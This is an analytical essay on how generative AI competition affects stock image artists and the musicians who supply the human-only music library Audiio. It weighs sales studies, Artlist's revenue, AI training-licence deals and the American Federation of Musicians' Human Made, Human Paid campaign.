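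Sales of images made without AI fell by about 38% in the larger markets, which cover common subjects, and 23% in the smaller ones. In a music library, calm piano would be a large market and hurdy-gurdy waltzes a very small one. The 2026 estimates suggest that artists working without AI adapted by moving into niches, while AI images clustered around similar features. A human-only library might also move into niches by signing more hurdy-gurdy players and fewer pianists, although most customers want piano music.

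Legal paperwork gave artists only limited help against AI competition. A picture of a recognisable person needs a signed release, which is harder to supply for an AI image. In markets where most pictures showed people, artists working without AI cut their output by 17%, compared with 23% elsewhere, but their sales fell by about 30% in both groups of markets. If music buyers behave the same way, better legal paperwork could encourage musicians to keep recording without bringing them more customers.

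Uploads made without AI also fell by about 14% in the six months between the announcement and the policy, before AI images could affect sales, so artists seem to have responded to what they expected. This suggests Read's promise might help Audiio even if customers ignore it, because musicians who believe a library will stay human-only may be more willing to send it their best work.

### Other artists, other results

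Research on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, suggests that AI's effect on human creators depends on the kind of work. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found that among artists who didn't adopt AI as a main tool, illustrators posted significantly less after a prominent image generator launched, but comic artists were less affected. Comics need characters who look the same in every panel, which was hard to achieve with an image generator. Composers may be similarly protected when a documentary series needs one theme in several moods, but less so when a charity film needs a single cue.

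*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang et al., 2023) reports a natural experiment in which prices fell but human creators got more orders and more revenue, the opposite of crowding out. Established creators benefited most, and Zhang et al. advise them to bring AI into their own work. Musicians who supply a human-only library like Audiio may be unable to follow that advice without breaking its rules, so the result is more encouraging for musicians who use AI.

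### How far music resembles images

The image marketplace differs from Audiio's market in several ways. It showed AI images in the same search results as human ones, whereas Artlist keeps generated music out of its catalogue and lets customers generate their own. A pianist on Artlist doesn't have to compete with many generated piano pieces for a high search ranking, but she earns nothing when a customer generates a track instead of searching the catalogue.

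Image buyers also prefer pictures that nobody has used, and 73% of the images in the sample had never sold. A library can license the same song to any number of filmmakers, so a popular recording may keep earning money for years after AI music generators arrive. This should protect musicians with established tracks more than newcomers.

Searching for music also takes longer than searching for images, because an editor has to listen to each track, while a designer can reject twenty pictures at a glance. Large numbers of poor generated tracks would therefore waste more of a customer's time than the same number of poor images. This is the best argument for the second prediction.

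Some image buyers already complain about the number of AI-generated images on stock sites. In PetaPixel's *Designers Complain AI is Making Stock Photo Websites ‘Unusable’* (2025), one designer wrote that AI images kept getting past Adobe Stock's filter, and another claimed to spend twice as long sorting through results. By May 2025, almost half of the images on Adobe Stock were AI-generated. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) describes photographers who waited over two months for the site to publish their work, and reports that Adobe introduced upload limits.

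The complaints come from people annoyed enough to post them, and sales on the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied rose despite the extra images. But their data seem to end in 2024, so they may not cover the worst of the crowding. The designers' experience suggests buyers want a filter that works, and a human-only library could offer one if its detector were reliable.

The second prediction is plausible but almost untested. The image site charged the same price for every image, so the study couldn't measure whether buyers who want a filter would also pay more for human work. The study also compared parts of a single site, and no researcher has followed customers as they chose between a human-only library and one with AI.

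### What Artlist and Audiio earn

Artlist's finances could be read as evidence that selling generated music pays. In January, Artlist (2026) reported annual recurring revenue of $260 million for 2025 and 50% growth over the previous year. Annual recurring revenue is what a company's current subscriptions would bring in over a year if nobody joined or left. On 20 April, Artlist (2026) announced that the figure had reached $300 million.

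But the music generator contributed nothing to the $260 million, because Artlist didn't release it until March. It had been on sale for only 25 days when Artlist announced the $300 million, which also includes subscriptions to its human-made music, footage and sound effects. Artlist doesn't break the figure down by product. It says adoption of its AI tools rose sevenfold in 2025, so AI probably helped it grow, but those tools were for pictures and speech.

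The figures are more useful for showing the scale of Audiio's competition. Audiio does not appear to have published revenue or subscriber numbers since Read's letter. If all 100,000 filmmakers in its community paid $199 a year, it would earn $19.9 million from subscriptions, about a fifteenth of Artlist's total. The true figure is probably much lower, because the community may include people who don't pay and lifetime members who paid once.

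Artlist doesn't need to make a profit on generated music, because it can include a generator to keep customers who came for AI video. Those customers then have less reason to pay for Audiio separately, even if they like its songs a little better. Audiio's arguments about quality don't help much against this bundle unless customers want its music enough to pay for a second subscription.

### What musicians earn from a library and from AI

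Audiio doesn't disclose what it pays musicians, so any estimate of their income from it is a guess. If all 100,000 filmmakers paid $199 and Audiio passed on half, the share that Winamp pays from its net revenue, its 1,000 musicians would earn an average of about $10,000 a year. If only one filmmaker in ten paid, the average would drop to $1,000, and some of that would go to labels and publishers. By comparison, Epidemic's artists can earn several thousand dollars in advance for a single track.

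Musicians can now also earn money from the companies that build generators. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* reports that when Suno released its v6 models in September, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that the label's artists and songwriters would share in revenue from Suno's more than 2 million paying subscribers. Each dollar they received per subscriber per month would add up to about $24 million a year. Axios' account of Kyncl's note doesn't include how much they will receive or how Warner will divide it. An independent composer who supplies Audiio and has no contract with Warner is unlikely to get any of it.

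Independent musicians can also license their music to AI companies. On 18 November the distributor Symphonic agreed to let its artists license recordings to Sonilo, a start-up whose software generates music and sound effects to match video footage. The companies haven't disclosed the payment terms, but Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) describes the terms of Symphonic's general AI programme. Artists receive 80% of the net revenue that Symphonic collects, with no guaranteed minimum. They must include their whole account, not just selected songs, and can't freely opt out during their distribution agreement. After they leave, licences already granted can continue, and a developer can't simply remove a song from a model trained on it.

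LANDR, the automated mastering company, has more than 30,000 artists in its opt-in programme for AI training and planned its first payouts for July 2026, according to AudioTechnology's *Next Phase for Fair AI* (2026). LANDR also set aside $1 million for advances, or about $33 per artist if divided equally. The advances won't be equal and are only part of what LANDR will pay, but the sum suggests that for most musicians training fees are a small supplement to other income.

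Licensing may also reduce that other income. Sonilo sells to video creators and production teams, the same customers Audiio wants as subscribers. Suppose a pianist earns $300 a year from a library and accepts $33 to let a developer train a generator on her music. If the generator then reduces her library income by more than 11%, she loses money overall. Refusing might not help, because the developer can train on music by other pianists who accept, and she would then lose the library income without getting the $33. Each musician may therefore be right to accept an offer that leaves them all worse off.

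### What the musicians' union wants

In October, the American Federation of Musicians began a campaign called Human Made, Human Paid, shortly before it was due to resume talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records on 3 November. The talks concern the agreement that governs the employment of musicians who play on recordings. The union wants consent and credit for musicians, and a share of the money when a label licenses their recordings to AI companies.

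The campaign matters most to session musicians, who play on other people's records. Kyncl promised a share of Suno's revenue to "artists and songwriters", which might not include session musicians. The Trichordist, a blog that campaigns for artists, argues that owning the copyright in a recording doesn't automatically give a label the rights to a performer's voice or identity. The union's president, Tino Gagliardi, accuses the labels of trying to profit from AI deals while "cutting working musicians out of the equation".

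Even if the union gets everything it wants, the agreement would cover those record companies and not Audiio. Audiio could still adopt the same rules by promising to ask its musicians before licensing any recording for AI training and to publish what it pays them. It would give up very little by doing so if it has no plans to sell training data.

### When refusing generated music helps musicians

Audiio's rule keeps generated tracks out of its catalogue, but it can't stop customers from leaving. The stock image estimates give a rough idea of how many it could lose before the rule hurt its musicians. Human artists sold 28% less after the site admitted AI images, although the site as a whole sold more. If music followed the same pattern, musicians would be better off in a library that refused generated tracks as long as it lost less than 28% of its sales by doing so. If Audiio lost 40% of its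 sales to Artlist, its musicians would earn more by competing with generated tracks in a larger catalogue.

The threshold for music could be quite different. It also applies to musicians as a group, so some would gain and others lose on either side of it. The threshold assumes that musicians' pay rises and falls with sales, but Audiio could keep every customer and still reduce the share it pays musicians, and nothing in Read's letter would prevent that.
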